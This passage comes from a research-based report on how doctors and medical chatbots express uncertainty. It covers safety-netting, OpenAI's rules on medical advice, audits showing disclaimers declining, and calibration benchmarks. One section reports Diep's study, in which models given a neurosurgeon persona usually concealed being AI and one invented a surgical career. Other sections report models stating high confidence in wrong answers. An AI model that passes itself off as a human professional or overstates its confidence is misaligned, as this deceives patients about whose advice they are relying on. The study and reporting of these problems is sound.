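Clinicians agree more closely with each other about what these expressions mean, at least on average. In *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability* (1986), physicians, medical students and other professionals assigned percentages to 12 expressions, and the three groups' medians were almost the same. Patients may still read the same expressions quite differently, and similar medians can hide a wide spread among individual doctors.

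Pighin and Bonnefon (2011) describe an earlier finding that when people thought a speaker had said "possible" to be tactful, they took the bad news to be very likely. A doctor who gently tells a patient that a complication is "possible" may therefore frighten them more than one who bluntly gives a figure.

Adding a number seems to be the best available remedy for misread probability words. In an online experiment with 924 people, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019, *Verbal probabilities*) tested ways of explaining the probability words that American intelligence agencies use. Readers' interpretations came substantially closer to the intended meaning only when the range appeared in brackets beside the word, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Most patients also seem to want numbers. In 10 of the 12 groups that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, the majority preferred numbers, alone or with words.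 Doctors often leave them out. In one survey that the review cites, family physicians had used numbers or graphs to describe heart risk in only 27% of visits.

Expressing a bad estimate as a number doesn't make it more accurate. For many combinations of symptoms, nobody has counted how often each possible cause is the actual one, so "about 15%" would be a guess, even though it looks like a measurement.

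### Safety-netting

Doctors who are unsure can tell patients which symptoms to watch for at home and what to do if they appear, which is called safety-netting. For example, a doctor might send a man with chest pain home after normal heart tests and tell him to call an ambulance if the pain comes back, lasts more than ten minutes and spreads to his arms. He can follow that advice without knowing how likely he is to have heart disease.

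In *Role of communicating diagnostic uncertainty in the safety-netting process*, Cox, Hatfield and Fritz (2024) asked 36 hospital doctors in England what they would tell a typical patient in three such cases.

| Case | Doctors who gave a safety net | Of these, doctors who said the diagnosis might be wrong or serious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chest pain | 32 of 36 | 12 |
| Severe headache | 29 of 36 | 1 |
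| Change in bowel habit | 17 of 36 | 1 |

Most doctors told the patient what to watch for but not why. Their advice to identical patients also varied widely. For the man with chest pain, one doctor's advice was to "pop to your GP" if concerned, while others wanted him to phone for an ambulance. Only one of the 78 safety nets included a fixed period after which the patient should seek help.

The case for safety-netting rests mainly on common sense. Cox and colleagues quote an earlier systematic review whose most compelling finding was how little empirical research existed. *In Defence of Causing Patients to Worry* (Cox and Fritz, 2025) reports that research is still lacking on whether telling patients that the doctor is unsure makes them return when they should, or improves their health.

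A study of missed cancers indirectly supports the idea that patients are more likely to return if their doctor admits uncertainty, since it found that patients often took an early diagnosis of a harmless condition as final. But in the video experiment, the uncertain doctor raised people's stated likelihood of returning by only 0.31 points out of ten, which was not statistically significant. Most participants already said they would return, which left little room for an increase. Saying so in a questionnaire is also easier than going back to a hospital at night.

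### How far this applies to chatbots

Doctors have usually examined the patient before they say they are unsure. In the headache case, the doctors said "a bleed is unlikely" because the man's physical examination, blood tests and brain scan were normal. A chatbot may use the same words when it has only a typed description, and the user could reasonably but wrongly give them the same weight.

How well patients know the doctor also matters. Gordon's patients were seeing doctors at a clinic they attended regularly, and in Ogden's survey, patients who had more experience with their doctor tolerated uncertainty better. The volunteers in the video experiments were judging a stranger on a screen, which is closer to a chatbot user's situation. Those experiments may therefore apply to chatbots better than the recorded visits do, although people may expect different things from a machine. A later section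 covers experiments on whether a chatbot's "I'm not sure, but" changes what users believe.

The frowns and pauses that had a harmful effect in the Dutch experiment have no obvious equivalent in typed text. Text also leaves out a doctor's reassuring manner, so a chatbot has to rely on its wording alone.

Follow-up is the hardest part for a chatbot to copy. A chatbot can write safety-net advice as well as a doctor can, and could easily include the timescale that nearly every doctor left out. But a patient told by a doctor to "come back if it gets worse" can return to someone who can repeat the scan. The chatbot has to send the user to somebody else, who may know nothing about the first conversation.

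## What developers ask for and what chatbots say

AI companies publish rules for how their chatbots should answer medical questions, and researchers have counted how often the answers contain disclaimers and referrals. OpenAI's rules allow a model to leave out "I'm not a doctor" as long as it tells the user when to get medical help.

### OpenAI's rules for medical answers

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI says the document is partly a description and partly a target, so its models may not yet follow every rule.

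Under the October 2025 version, the model should inform the user on medical, legal and financial questions without giving "definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional". It should also add a short disclaimer, a referral where appropriate, or both.

OpenAI illustrates the rule with a user who gets dizzy and can't see after standing up too quickly. The approved answer hedges, saying that this typically comes from a sudden drop in blood pressure. It lists causes from dehydration to heart conditions, suggests standing up slowly, and advises the user to see a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe. It has no disclaimer. The rejected answer gives only a diagnosis, "You have orthostatic hypotension."

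In other examples, the reply OpenAI rejects includes a disclaimer. When a user says they might kill themselves, one rejected reply begins "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one" and then gives a helpline. The approved reply also gives a helpline, but starts with sympathy. When a user asks whether to buy a certain stock, the rejected reply opens with "I'm not a licensed financial advisor" and offers almost nothing else. The approved reply also gives no direct advice, but it explains why index funds suit most people and offers to look up analysts' reports. OpenAI seems to object to disclaimers that push the user away or replace help.

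The model can also be cautious by asking a question. If a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle, OpenAI wants the model to ask for the name of the medicine rather than guess that the pill is ibuprofen or just say "I can't answer that."

A separate rule covers uncertainty. The model should express it whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does, and more explicitly when a mistake could cause serious harm. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

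1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

This ranking doesn't include how much worse each outcome is than the one above it, so it can't settle when to hedge. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points. A model that maximised its average score would never need to hedge, because it would do best to answer confidently when it was more likely right than wrong and to stay silent otherwise. But if a confident wrong answer scores −10, hedging is best whenever the chance of being right is between 50% and 90%. The case for hedging in medicine depends on how much damage a confident mistake does, and OpenAI leaves the model to judge that.

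OpenAI also prefers phrases such as "I think" and "it might be" to percentages, unless someone asks for numbers. This fits poorly with the research on probability words, which found that readers disagreed widely about what "rare" means and that adding a number helped most. By default, the man with the potassium reading of 6.8 would hear that the reading is "probably" false, but not that it has a one-in-six chance of being real. The preference makes more sense if the model's percentages are unreliable, which the next section examines.

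The two rules also differ in who can override them. A company that builds an app on OpenAI's models can switch off the rule on medical advice, but an ordinary user can't. The uncertainty rule is a guideline, which a user can override even implicitly. A user who writes "just give me a straight answer" might get a reply that has no hedges but still includes the referral.

### Where the demands pull apart

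OpenAI has also tried to make its models less cautious in tone. According to its *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback. That August, the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Model Spec. A model can use fewer caveats and still be clear about its limits only if it can tell which caveats are necessary. Most people advised to see a doctor about a sore calf don't need the advice, but it is vital for the few who have a blood clot.

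OpenAI's usage policies, which govern what its customers may do, seem stricter than the Model Spec. Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Clears the Air, No ChatGPT Health or Legal Information Ban* quotes the October 2025 version, which rules out using ChatGPT for "tailored advice that requires a license", such as medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. After the betting platform Kalshi claimed that ChatGPT would stop giving health advice, Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's medical AI work, replied that the model's behavior had not changed. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reports that earlier versions of the policy already included the line about licenses.

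Read literally, the policy would rule out much of what people use ChatGPT for. Someone who asks about their own potassium result wants tailored advice, usually with no professional involved. OpenAI now also offers a feature that compares a user's new lab results with their old ones. The right explanation of a result sometimes includes telling the user to go to hospital that day, which would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that explaining results is only giving information.

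Other companies have similar restrictions. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, note that developers restrict medical advice in their usage policies and remind users inside the product not to rely on it for medical decisions. Anthropic's rule that a professional must review AI-assisted medical decisions puts the duty on whoever uses the model. Anthropic also trains Claude to acknowledge its limits, which affects what every user reads.

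Google says that AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, let readers know when they should consult an expert or double-check what they have read. But Gregory reports in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that the Guardian found no such warning when users first see the medical advice. Pat Pataranutaporn of MIT told the newspaper that a disclaimer interrupts people's automatic trust and prompts them to read more critically. If so, it has to appear before or beside the advice, because someone who reads one sentence and closes the page won't see a warning further down.

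Models also don't always follow their developers' rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six companies. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average for following OpenAI's rules, but did worse on the rule about regulated advice. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on Anthropic's equivalent document, its constitution for Claude. In the main comparison, each model judged its own answers, so a model that misunderstood a rule could have missed its own violations. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are also well behind current models.

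### The fall in disclaimers

The main evidence that disclaimers have declined comes from *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, by Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025). They collected 500 medical questions of the kind people type into search engines, 100 in each of five categories, and had a physician review them. Between February and April 2025, they asked every model each question three times.

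They then searched the answers for statements such as "I am an AI" and "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and checked by hand. Advice to consult a physician did not count, so a model that told every user to see a doctor could still be recorded as giving no disclaimers.

| Year of release | Average share of answers with a disclaimer | Rates for individual models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo (the only model) 26.3% |
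| 2023 | 12.4% | GPT-4 16.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 14.7%, Grok Beta 6% |
| 2024 | 7.5% | Gemini 1.5 Flash 57.2%, Claude 3 Opus 7.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5%, and others |
| 2025 | 0.97% | Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.8%, GPT-4.5 0%, Grok 3 0% |

Sharma and colleagues estimate that disclaimers fell by 8.1 percentage points a year. That estimate comes from a straight line through four yearly averages, the first of which is based on a single model. The 2024 average would also be much lower without Gemini 1.5 Flash. The 2025 models almost never included a disclaimer, but it is less certain that the decline was steady. The years are when each model came out, but the researchers tested them all in 2025, so the figures don't show exactly what a ChatGPT user saw in 2022.

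The 2022 figure also gives a misleading impression of how cautious GPT-3.5 Turbo was about ordinary medicine:

| Category of question | GPT-3.5 Turbo | All models and years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health | 80.7% | 12.6% |
| Symptoms and treatment | 27.3% | 14.1% |
| Emergencies | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Tests and lab results | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| Medication safety and interactions | 0.3% | 2.5% |

About 60% of the chatbot's disclaimers were in answers about mental health. In the other four categories, it included one in about 13% of answers. It hardly ever included one when people asked whether two drugs were safe together, although a wrong answer to that question can be very dangerous.

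Companies can abruptly change how often their chatbots include disclaimers when explaining lab results. None of the three 2023 models included one. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, released in 2024, included one 99% of the time, but no 2025 model did, including its successor, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The 2025 models also included no disclaimers in their answers about emergencies or medication.

### Disclaimers on medical images

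Sharma and colleagues also showed 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions to models that can read images, with questions such as "What does my mammogram mean?" They report that the average disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% for the 2023 models to 1.05% for the 2025 models.

The second figure doesn't match the paper's results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. Claude 3.7 Sonnet included them for 3.1% of skin images and no other images, while GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never did. The average across the four models and three kinds of image is about 10%. The same calculation for 2023 gives 20%, close to the published figure. So the rate of disclaimers on images seems to have roughly halved, with Gemini accounting for nearly all that remained.

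Models were more likely to include a disclaimer when the image showed something serious. Radiologists grade mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, where 1 is normal and 5 is highly suggestive of cancer. GPT-4 Turbo included a disclaimer for 34% of all mammograms but 52% of those graded 5. This is the crude hedge described earlier, a disclaimer that appears mainly on risky answers. It could mislead a woman whose cancer the model had missed, because she would be less likely to see the warning.

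More accurate models included fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64 between accuracy and disclaimer rate, which Sharma and colleagues find worrying. However, newer models tend to be more accurate, and companies may have cut disclaimers from them for unrelated reasons, so the correlation can't show that models drop disclaimers because they are more likely to be right.

### Mental health answers in 2026

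Flathers and colleagues counted referrals as well as disclaimers, and tested much newer models. They wrote 19 short descriptions of people, 17 with conditions such as depression, insomnia or schizophrenia and two with ordinary grief or stress. Each description had three versions, written as if by a clinician, a family member or the person described. The clinician's version of the depression case begins "Moderate major depressive disorder: low mood, anhedonia, low energy", while the patient's begins "Ive been really depressed for like 4 months now."

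The researchers followed each description with one of five questions, asking either what the model would recommend in general or whether it would recommend any medications, therapies, procedures or apps. They gave every combination to each of 41 models three times, which produced 35,055 answers. Another model then checked each answer for a referral and a disclaimer.

It found a referral in 85% of the answers and a disclaimer in only 11%. The referral figure may be too high, because people who coded 200 of the answers found a referral in 74% of them. Two people coding the same answer disagreed about referrals almost a quarter of the time. It isn't always obvious whether "a therapist can teach you this technique" is advice to see a therapist. People agreed far more often about disclaimers.

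Referrals and disclaimers both varied with who seemed to be asking. Answers to patients and family members included a referral 95% of the time and a disclaimer 14% of the time, compared with 66% and 6% for clinicians. Fewer referrals seem sensible when the person asking is already a psychiatrist. Some of the difference may also come from whether the question included a diagnosis, because the clinician's version always named the condition, while the patient's version did so in at most seven of the 17 cases.

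Twenty-one of the 41 models included disclaimers in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus included them in 91%. Seven models produced about 70% of all the disclaimers. The table covers only answers to patients and shows the oldest and newest model that Flathers and colleagues tested from each developer.

| Developer | Oldest model: disclaimers | Newest model: disclaimers | Newest model: referrals |
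| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 2% | Claude Fable 5: 2% | 99% |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 12% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0% | 100% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 62% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 1% | 93% |
| xAI | Grok 4.3: 56% | Grok 4.6: 40% | 100% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3: 2% | Mistral Medium 3.5: 1% | 76% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-8B: 8% | Qwen 3.8 Max: 4% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash: 24% | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 28% | 99% |
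| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6: 27% | Kimi K3: 1% | 95% |

Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern across developers or generations. Six of the eight newest models have disclaimer rates of 4% or below, which suggests that disclaimers are becoming rarer. However, the rate for Alibaba's models rose from 8% to 91% before falling to 4%. xAI's Grok 3 never included a disclaimer in the earlier audit, but its successor, Grok 4.3, included one in more than half of its answers to patients.

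### What patients are less likely to hear

Cautious answers can also leave information out. Lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant, is the only drug that American regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. When Flathers and colleagues asked the models for general recommendations, the drug appeared in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% of answers to family members and 18% of answers to patients. For 25 of the 41 models, it appeared in every answer to clinicians and in no answers to patients. When the question was specifically about medication, it appeared in 79% of answers to patients.

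So a patient who didn't think to ask about drugs would usually not learn that an approved one exists. One reason to hold back is that the models rated the same drug as a poor choice for anorexia, bulimia and bipolar disorder, where it carries serious risks, and a patient's description of losing control around food could fit more than one eating disorder. A referral is useful because a doctor can tell the conditions apart. But the model could also name the drug and explain why it needs a doctor's assessment, so that the patient could ask about it at the appointment.

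In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to recommend specific treatments or medication in conversations about mental health. Even so, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were among only four models that mentioned lisdexamfetamine to clinicians, family members and patients alike without being asked about medication.

When models did mention riskier drugs, they nearly always attached a specific warning. Benzodiazepines are sedatives that can relieve anxiety but also cause dependence. Of 541 answers that mentioned one, 539 warned about dependence, set a time limit or said it shouldn't be the first choice. Clinicians were more likely than patients and family members to get doses along with the warnings. For example, when models mentioned antipsychotics for obsessive-compulsive disorder, they gave a dose in 80 of 211 mentions to clinicians and 4 of 82 to patients and family members.

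A company could make this difference a formal policy by giving clinicians the details and everyone else a referral. Flathers and colleagues point out that the chatbot would then have to identify who is asking. If it relied on writing style alone, a patient could get the clinician's answer by imitating a medical chart, and a nurse who types casually might get the simplified one.

### Why the two audits give different figures

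The earlier audit found disclaimers in about 1% of answers from the 2025 models, and the later one found them in 11% of answers overall. The first figure averages four models from four American companies. The second covers 41 models from eight developers, including several Chinese ones, and a few of these add disclaimers constantly, so the higher figure doesn't mean that disclaimers came back.

The subject matter also differs. Flathers and colleagues asked only about mental health, the category in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had added the most disclaimers, so one might expect a higher disclaimer rate for this reason alone.

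But the form of the question matters too, even for one model and one branch of medicine. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which appears in both audits, included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers to the mental health questions of Sharma and colleagues, but in only 12% of its answers to patients and 24% of its answers to family members in the later audit. The first set of questions consisted of short search queries, while the second described a case and asked for a recommendation. The counting method may explain part of the gap, since one team searched for set phrases and the other relied on a model's judgment.

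Both teams sent their questions through the interface that software developers use, so they didn't test what people see in an ordinary chat. The consumer apps add the company's own instructions, and often memory of past conversations and web search, any of which could change the wording. The apps also show generic notices, which neither audit counted.

### Explanations for the decline

Nobody outside the companies knows for certain why disclaimers became rarer. Sharma and colleagues point out that developers don't publish how their safety features work, so outsiders can't link the decline to a particular change in training. They suggest that models may produce fluent, engaging conversation at the expense of disclaimers. They also suggest that answers about images included more disclaimers at first because reading images was a newer ability and developers may have regarded it as closer to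 diagnosis.

Pataranutaporn gives a commercial explanation for dropping disclaimers. He argues that users worry less without them. He also told O'Donnell that companies hope people will use the tools responsibly, and that leaving the judgment to users frees a company from the obligation to give correct advice. This motive could equally favor keeping disclaimers, since they can also shift blame.

User complaints are a simpler explanation for the decline. OpenAI has said that it cut unnecessary caveats in a March 2026 update because of feedback, but most of the decline came before then. The update shows that the company responds to such complaints but not that they caused the earlier drop.

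Companies may have replaced disclaimers with referrals, which OpenAI's rule permits. The later audit gives this only limited support, because GPT-3.5 Turbo already referred 94% of patients to a professional, and OpenAI's newest models refer practically all of them. The disclaimer was mostly an addition to these referrals, so a company that considered it redundant could remove it and still direct nearly every patient to a professional.

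Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is and how easily the user might misunderstand. A disclaimer that grew stronger in more dangerous cases would act as a hedge or a referral, and would need to be as accurate as one. A later section covers experiments on whether disclaimers change what people do.

### Chatbots that play a professional

A company can also instruct a chatbot to act as a professional. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) tested how this affects whether a model reveals that it is an AI. Diep tested sixteen models with publicly available weights under six sets of instructions, using separate conversations. Two sets were neutral, and the others gave the model the identity of a neurosurgeon, a financial advisor, a small business owner or a classical musician. Diep then asked four questions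 about the model's expertise and knowledge, such as how it had acquired that knowledge, but never asked directly whether it was an AI.

| Instructions | Answers that revealed the model was an AI |
| --- | --- |
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| No instructions | 99.8% |
| Financial advisor | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

On the first question, only 3.8% of the "neurosurgeons" revealed that they were AI. In one conversation, a model described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations over 25 years. Diep had told the neurosurgeon models that they were renowned and had 25 years of experience, while the financial advisor's instructions mentioned helping hundreds of clients. The difference in disclosure between the two roles may therefore come from the wording of the instructions as much as from the profession.

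The near-perfect rate under neutral instructions is compatible with the audits of disclaimers. Asking a model where its knowledge comes from prompts it to mention its training much more directly than asking about a rash does. Diep also counted any acknowledgment of being an AI, even if the model stayed in character for the rest of the answer.

In a second experiment, Diep tried three changes to the neurosurgeon's instructions. With the original wording, the models revealed that they were AI in 22.7% of answers, slightly less often than in the first experiment. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised this only to 26.2%. Telling the models that they were "roleplaying as" a neurosurgeon lowered it to 12.4%. But adding the sentence "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%, while the models kept their role.

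The models can evidently disclose that they are AI while playing a surgeon, and a company can make this far more common with one sentence. Disclosure rose by more than 10 percentage points in 12 of the 16 models, but the individual changes ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of almost 90, so a company would have to test the sentence on its own model. Even with the sentence, a third of the answers on average didn't disclose it. Larger models didn't reliably disclose more often than smaller ones.

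Diep didn't test the closed models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, used only one wording for each role, and didn't ask for medical advice. The results are most relevant to apps where a company gives a model a doctor's name and manner. Users of these apps have the greatest need for a not-a-doctor disclaimer, and some laws restrict chatbots from implying that they hold a licence, as a later section explains. Hedges can't replace that disclaimer, because the model that claimed 25 years of surgical experience also acknowledged uncertainty and limits to its knowledge, much as a careful human surgeon would.

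## Whether a model's words match its accuracy

Researchers test whether a model hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong by giving it questions with known answers and comparing how confident its answers are with how often they are right. Most use multiple-choice questions from medical exams, which are easy to mark, and ask the model to give its confidence as a percentage, which is easier to score than a phrase like "I think". Someone asking a chatbot about a rash gets neither a list of possible answers nor a percentage, so these tests are only a rough guide to ordinary chats.

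### Calibration error, worked through

The usual score is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, with more weight for bands that hold more answers:

ECE = sum over all bands of (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The vertical bars mean that 10 points too confident counts the same as 10 points too modest. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 medical questions, with these invented results:

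| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Share × gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.030 |
| 60% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.040 |

The ECE is 0.095, so confidence and accuracy differ by 9.5 percentage points on average. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

However, a model can also score 0 without showing the reader which answers to doubt. This chatbot got 74 of the 100 answers right, so its ECE would be zero if it had put 74% on every answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) therefore recommends measuring discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one,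 with ties counting as half. Random confidence scores 0.5 on average, perfect separation scores 1, and the chatbot in the table scores 0.75.

Yona and colleagues report that published AUROC values, which measure how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85 for factual questions. GPT-4 reached 0.79 at best on medical questions. They also simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it would also have to withhold 52% of its right answers. They therefore prefer hedging, which still gives the reader an answer.

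### Where the confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. This method, called verbalised confidence, works with any chatbot, but the number is generated text and may reflect habits of writing. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues found that "100%" is especially common in news articles and "50%" in books and Reddit comments, and they argue that models pick up such patterns.

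Researchers can also look at token probabilities. Before choosing the next token, which is a word or part of a word, a model computes a probability for each option. If it gives the letter B a 70% probability on a multiple-choice question, its confidence in B is 70%. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared the two methods on 2,487 American exam questions. Token probabilities predicted accuracy better for every model, though the difference was tiny for GPT-4o, one of the larger models tested. Companies don't always reveal these probabilities, which are also harder to interpret in a long answer because a model can word the same diagnosis in many ways.

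The remaining way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question repeatedly. If it answers roseola nine times out of ten, its confidence is counted as 90%. This takes several times as much computation as asking once, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

Researchers have to turn ordinary hedges into numbers to score them. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, had four models write sentences at different levels of confidence and paid people to rate 10,000 of them from 0 to 100. They then trained a small model to predict the ratings. Its typical error was about 7 points, half that of GPT-5 when asked directly for a rating. But they had discarded about three-quarters of the ratings, mostly for being too far from the average, so the scale makes people seem to agree more than they did.

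### Stated confidence on medical questions

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 exam questions, 100 from each of 20 medical specialties. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
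| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

GPT-5's calibration error was half that of GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-5 but more overconfident. The average calibration error ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, although some of that spread may be chance because each specialty had only 100 questions.

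A model that states 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10 because it is underconfident. An ECE of 0.10 therefore doesn't mean that at least one recommendation in ten is confidently wrong, contrary to what Boie and colleagues suggest.

Much newer models can still be overconfident. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in 93.2% of its answers to one set of medical questions and in 71.1% of its answers to a set of diagnosis questions. It made 180 of its 237 errors at that level of confidence, so a reader who checked only the less confident answers would have missed about three-quarters of the errors. When it stated between 80% and 90% confidence, it was right only 41.1% of the time. A stated confidence of 85% was therefore a useful warning of error, but only to a reader who knew the model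 was overconfident in that range.

The same benchmark tested Jev, a system that produces probabilities directly instead of writing them as text. Jev gave a probability of 90% or above to only 48 of its 346 wrong answers. But both systems were right about 94% of the time on roughly the half of their answers in which they were most confident. Jev's probabilities were less inflated but no more useful for choosing which answers to trust.

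Earlier models were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,965 questions. Average confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones.

In 2026, models' stated confidence about medical images still did not match their accuracy. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and the older GPT-4o mini on 318 cases. Each model's average confidence was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5, and it barely fell on cases that dermatologists found difficult. In *CardioLens* (2026), which uses heart scans, the average confidence of Google's Gemma 4 31B was 0.897 when it was right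 and 0.899 when it was wrong. Its confidence also rose from 0.78 to 0.90 as it received more images. A parent who uploads a photograph of a rash should probably ignore any confidence rating the model gives.

Developers can correct general overconfidence fairly easily. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) removed most of the calibration error from two open-weight models, which anyone can download, by adjusting the temperature, a single number that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. But this does little to change how the answers rank by confidence. Withholding the least confident answers helped substantially only with the most accurate model.

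### Doubt that a question can remove

A chatbot can be unsure because it lacks medical knowledge or because the user has left something out. Suppose the man with the potassium reading of 6.8 hasn't said whether he has kidney disease. In the earlier invented figures, the chance that his reading is real is 17% if he is well and 83% if his kidneys are diseased. If one in ten people tested has kidney disease, about 40% of all such readings are real. A chatbot that gave everyone with this reading a 40% chance that it was real would be perfectly calibrated, but the figure would be far too high for most of them and far too low for those in most danger. It would do much better to ask whether the user has kidney disease than to hedge.

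A patient can't resolve every doubt a chatbot has. If the chatbot doesn't know whether one of the patient's medicines raises potassium, it has to look that up or admit that it doesn't know. Yona and colleagues argue that a single confidence score can't separate doubts the user can resolve from those the user can't, and that the wording should show which kind the model has.

Models often guess when they should ask for missing information. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of 142 factual questions, 28 of them clinical. One version was complete, and the other omitted what the question was about, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models asked for the missing information only 33.7% of the time. When they answered anyway, 52% of the answers were wrong, and only 5.7% mentioned an assumption or the missing context. The researchers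 told the models to answer "accurately and concisely" and turned reasoning off or down to its lowest setting, which may have discouraged questions.

In *KlinikeBench* (2026), which simulates medical consultations, stronger models covered more of the questions that a doctor must ask. GPT-5.6 Sol covered 90.8%, Claude Opus 5 89.9% and GPT-6 Astra 88.0%, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4o. But asking questions is more natural in a consultation than in reply to a one-line message.

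Recognising that information is missing also seems harder than answering from complete information. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) tests models on health records. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.76 on cases where the answer was yes, but 0.67 both where the record lacked the information and where it was ambiguous. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.77, 0.65 and 0.61 on the same three groups.

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested GPT-5 and four older models on 500 medical exam questions. They first added warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete, without removing any details. GPT-5's average confidence fell only from 80.9% with no warning to 79.8% with the strongest one. They consider this a failure, but GPT-5 was still right about 83% of the time, so a larger drop wasn't warranted.

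The other experiment is more worrying. It replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which GPT-5 chose only 19% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-4o. However, GPT-5 was less sure of its wrong choices. Its confidence was above 80% for about a quarter of them, while GPT-4o's was above 80% for about 70%. The experiment is an imperfect test of missing clinical information, because the case description was complete and only the right answer was missing, so "None of these" would have been a fairer option.

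### Whether the hedges mean anything

People normally see only a model's words, so even a model with sensible internal confidence has to express it accurately. *MRI-Eval* (2026), which covers MRI physics and scanner operation, found no reliable relationship between hedges and errors in 5,460 free-text answers from four models. The AUROC was about 0.50, which is no better than chance.

The open-weight models that Sadi and colleagues tested did slightly better, at 0.56. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so a hedge justified some extra caution. But 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, so the lack of one was little reason to trust an answer.

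Sometimes a model is right more often when it sounds more confident, but its wording still overstates its accuracy. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) checked general-knowledge claims that a Qwen model made from memory. Claims with wording such as "I am confident" were right 79.9% of the time, those with "I believe" or "likely" 41.7%, and those with "not sure" or "possibly" 28.3%. A reader would reasonably take "likely" to mean right more than half the time. The model used no hedge in 67% of its answers, and 58.7% of those were right.

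Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested whether nine models could put known probabilities into words. They gave each model a list of simulated estimates, for example of a patient's chance of having cancer or a severe drug reaction. The model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for how certain the forecast was. The researchers scored, from 0 to 1, how well the order of the phrases matched the order of the numbers.

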